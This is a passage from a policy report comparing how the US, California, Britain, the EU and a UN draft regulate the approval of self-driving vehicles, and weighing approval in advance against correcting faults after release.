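No federal law required a safety case at the start of December 2026, though two bills would require one. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, manufacturers would have to certify that they had a safety case showing their system poses no unreasonable risk. The Act and a companion bill would also raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). If 90,000 cars each drove as much as Waymo's do, they would cover about 7 billion miles a year, about 26 times the miles Waymo had recorded by June 2026. At that mileage, a fault that caused one death every 500 million miles would cause about 14 deaths a year.

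Consumer Reports objected that companies would certify their own safety claims without independent verification, which is a serious weakness. But the bill would also require quarterly mileage reports, according to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026), so outsiders could calculate crash rates for companies that do not publish their miles. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that the version introduced in February would stop states from banning automated driving systems even in part, which could weaken California's powers.

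The SELF DRIVE Act passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February and has made little visible progress since. A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would require each manufacturer to define an operational design domain and would ban driving outside it. These rules would not have prevented the school-bus violations, which happened inside Waymo's domain.

In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that covers driverless trucks. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) explains that the Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard under which manufacturers show, through a safety case, that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill thus adopts the first of the four standards. The safety case would also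 have to show that the truck can recognise school buses and emergency vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

The full House never voted on the bill. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend the existing transport law again and leave the rest to the new Congress, which meets on January 3, 2027. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee, has said it will not start from scratch. The truck provisions may therefore return, although campaigners object that the bill would put untested vehicles on the road sooner.

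### California's permits

California controls driving more directly. A company needs separate permits from the DMV to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer a service to the public. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. To get the permit for public service, the company must describe its operational design domain, certify that the cars are designed to obey traffic law there, and summarise the testing that convinced it they are safe. The state sees more evidence than NHTSA does at this point, but it still relies largely on the company's own judgement that the cars are safe.

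In 2025, the DMV proposed revised rules that go further, requiring a safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. Testing over that distance can reveal common faults but provides almost no evidence about the risk of deaths. The proposal would also give the DMV more ways to restrict part of a service without suspending the whole permit.

Under a separate state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, they had no driver to ticket. The notices should give the DMV a record of violations that cause no crash, which federal crash reports miss. California can then restrict one kind of driving, as it did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

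### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before anyone can use it as self-driving. It judges the vehicle against a statement of safety principles, which ministers must write so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and roads in Great Britain become safer overall. The Act therefore combines the first two standards, and a fleet with an excellent average safety record could still fail the careful-driver standard. Authorised vehicles must also have an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences.

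The company behind an authorised vehicle stays responsible for how it drives. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, which gives regulators a stronger response to omissions like Cruise's in 2023. Most of this system is not yet in operation. The government has aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services under separate permits from spring 2026. Much also depends on the principles, because "careful and competent" does not specify how often a car may make errors comparable to illegally passing a stopped school bus in the US.

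EU Regulation 2022/1426 also requires approval before release. A national authority examines the developer's safety documents, audits how it manages safety, and has the vehicle tested on a track and on public roads. The developer must show that its system does not expose people to more risk than comparable human driving, and must report serious incidents after release. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only small production runs, with a limit for cars of 1,500 of each type per year. In 2025, the European Commission announced plans to loosen this limit, starting with cars that park themselves.

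Unusually, the regulation suggests a numerical safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the American rate. By the 3/R rule, showing from driving alone that a system meets the target would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. A developer limited to 1,500 cars a year could not drive that far in any reasonable time. The European authorities therefore have to rely on simulation, scenario tests and the developer's argument, despite the weaknesses of such evidence.

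In January 2026, a working group of the UN's vehicle forum, whose regulations many countries adopt, approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems. The forum was due to vote on it in June. Even if the forum adopts it then, the regulation could not take effect before early 2027. The draft uses the competent and careful driver as its benchmark and relies on a safety case, an audit, tests and monitoring after release. Countries that apply it could recognise each other's approvals. The United States is not bound by the agreement behind those approvals, so its manufacturers could keep certifying their own cars at home.

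| System | Who decides before release | Main standard | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The manufacturer | No unreasonable risk | Certification of equipment |
| California | The state, relying largely on the developer | Safe enough for public roads | Staged testing and a summary of results |
| UK | The government, once the Act is fully in force | Careful and competent driver, and safer roads overall | Assessment against the safety principles |
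| EU | A national approval authority | No more risk than comparable human driving | Audit, documents and tests |
| UN draft | A national approval authority | Competent and careful driver | Safety case, audit and tests |

None of these legal systems fully adopts Koopman and Widen's conditions. American federal law requires the least before release, but in one respect it comes closest, because NHTSA can force a recall over a single behaviour regardless of the fleet's average safety.

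### Approval in advance or correction afterwards

The case for approval in advance is that a fleet can repeat a harmful mistake before anyone outside the company knows about it. A regulator that must give permission can refuse until it has seen the design. It could have found Uber's braking delay, for example, in the design documents. A regulator that acts afterwards depends on complaints, news reports like the one that started the school-bus investigation, and honest reporting by companies like Cruise.

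However, an approval covers only the software the regulator has examined. The fault that caused Waymo's school-bus violations came with an August 2025 release, so an authority that had approved the cars in July would have had to check that release as well to catch it. Repairs are also new releases, so requiring approval for each release can delay them. At the rate of about 1.3 citations a week in Austin, a 30-day review of the repair would have allowed five or six more violations. An authority could approve urgent repairs first and review them later, but then it too would be correcting mistakes after the software was in use.

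Approval can also make people too confident that a system is safe. American aviation regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but flight-control software used on every aircraft of that type contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The regulators had left much of the assessment to Boeing, and a car regulator with few software engineers might well rely on carmakers in the same way.

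The best argument for correcting mistakes afterwards is that driving on public roads produces evidence nobody can get any other way. Waymo's 271 million miles exist because American regulators let it drive them before it could prove how safe it was. But this only justifies a fleet large enough to learn from. In a fleet of 20,000 cars that each drive as much as Waymo's do, a fault that kills once in 500 million miles has about a 96 per cent chance of appearing within a year. It would kill about three people in that year, compared with about three a week in a fleet of a million cars.

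A regulator could therefore let a fleet grow in steps and require evidence from each step before allowing the next. California's permits work a little like this, but they don't tie a fleet's size to its record by a fixed rule. Zoox's limit of 2,500 vehicles a year comes from a law about equipment, and the EU's limit of 1,500 comes from its rules for small production runs. Neither limit is based on how many cars it takes to find a rare fault, or how many people that fault could hurt before it is found.
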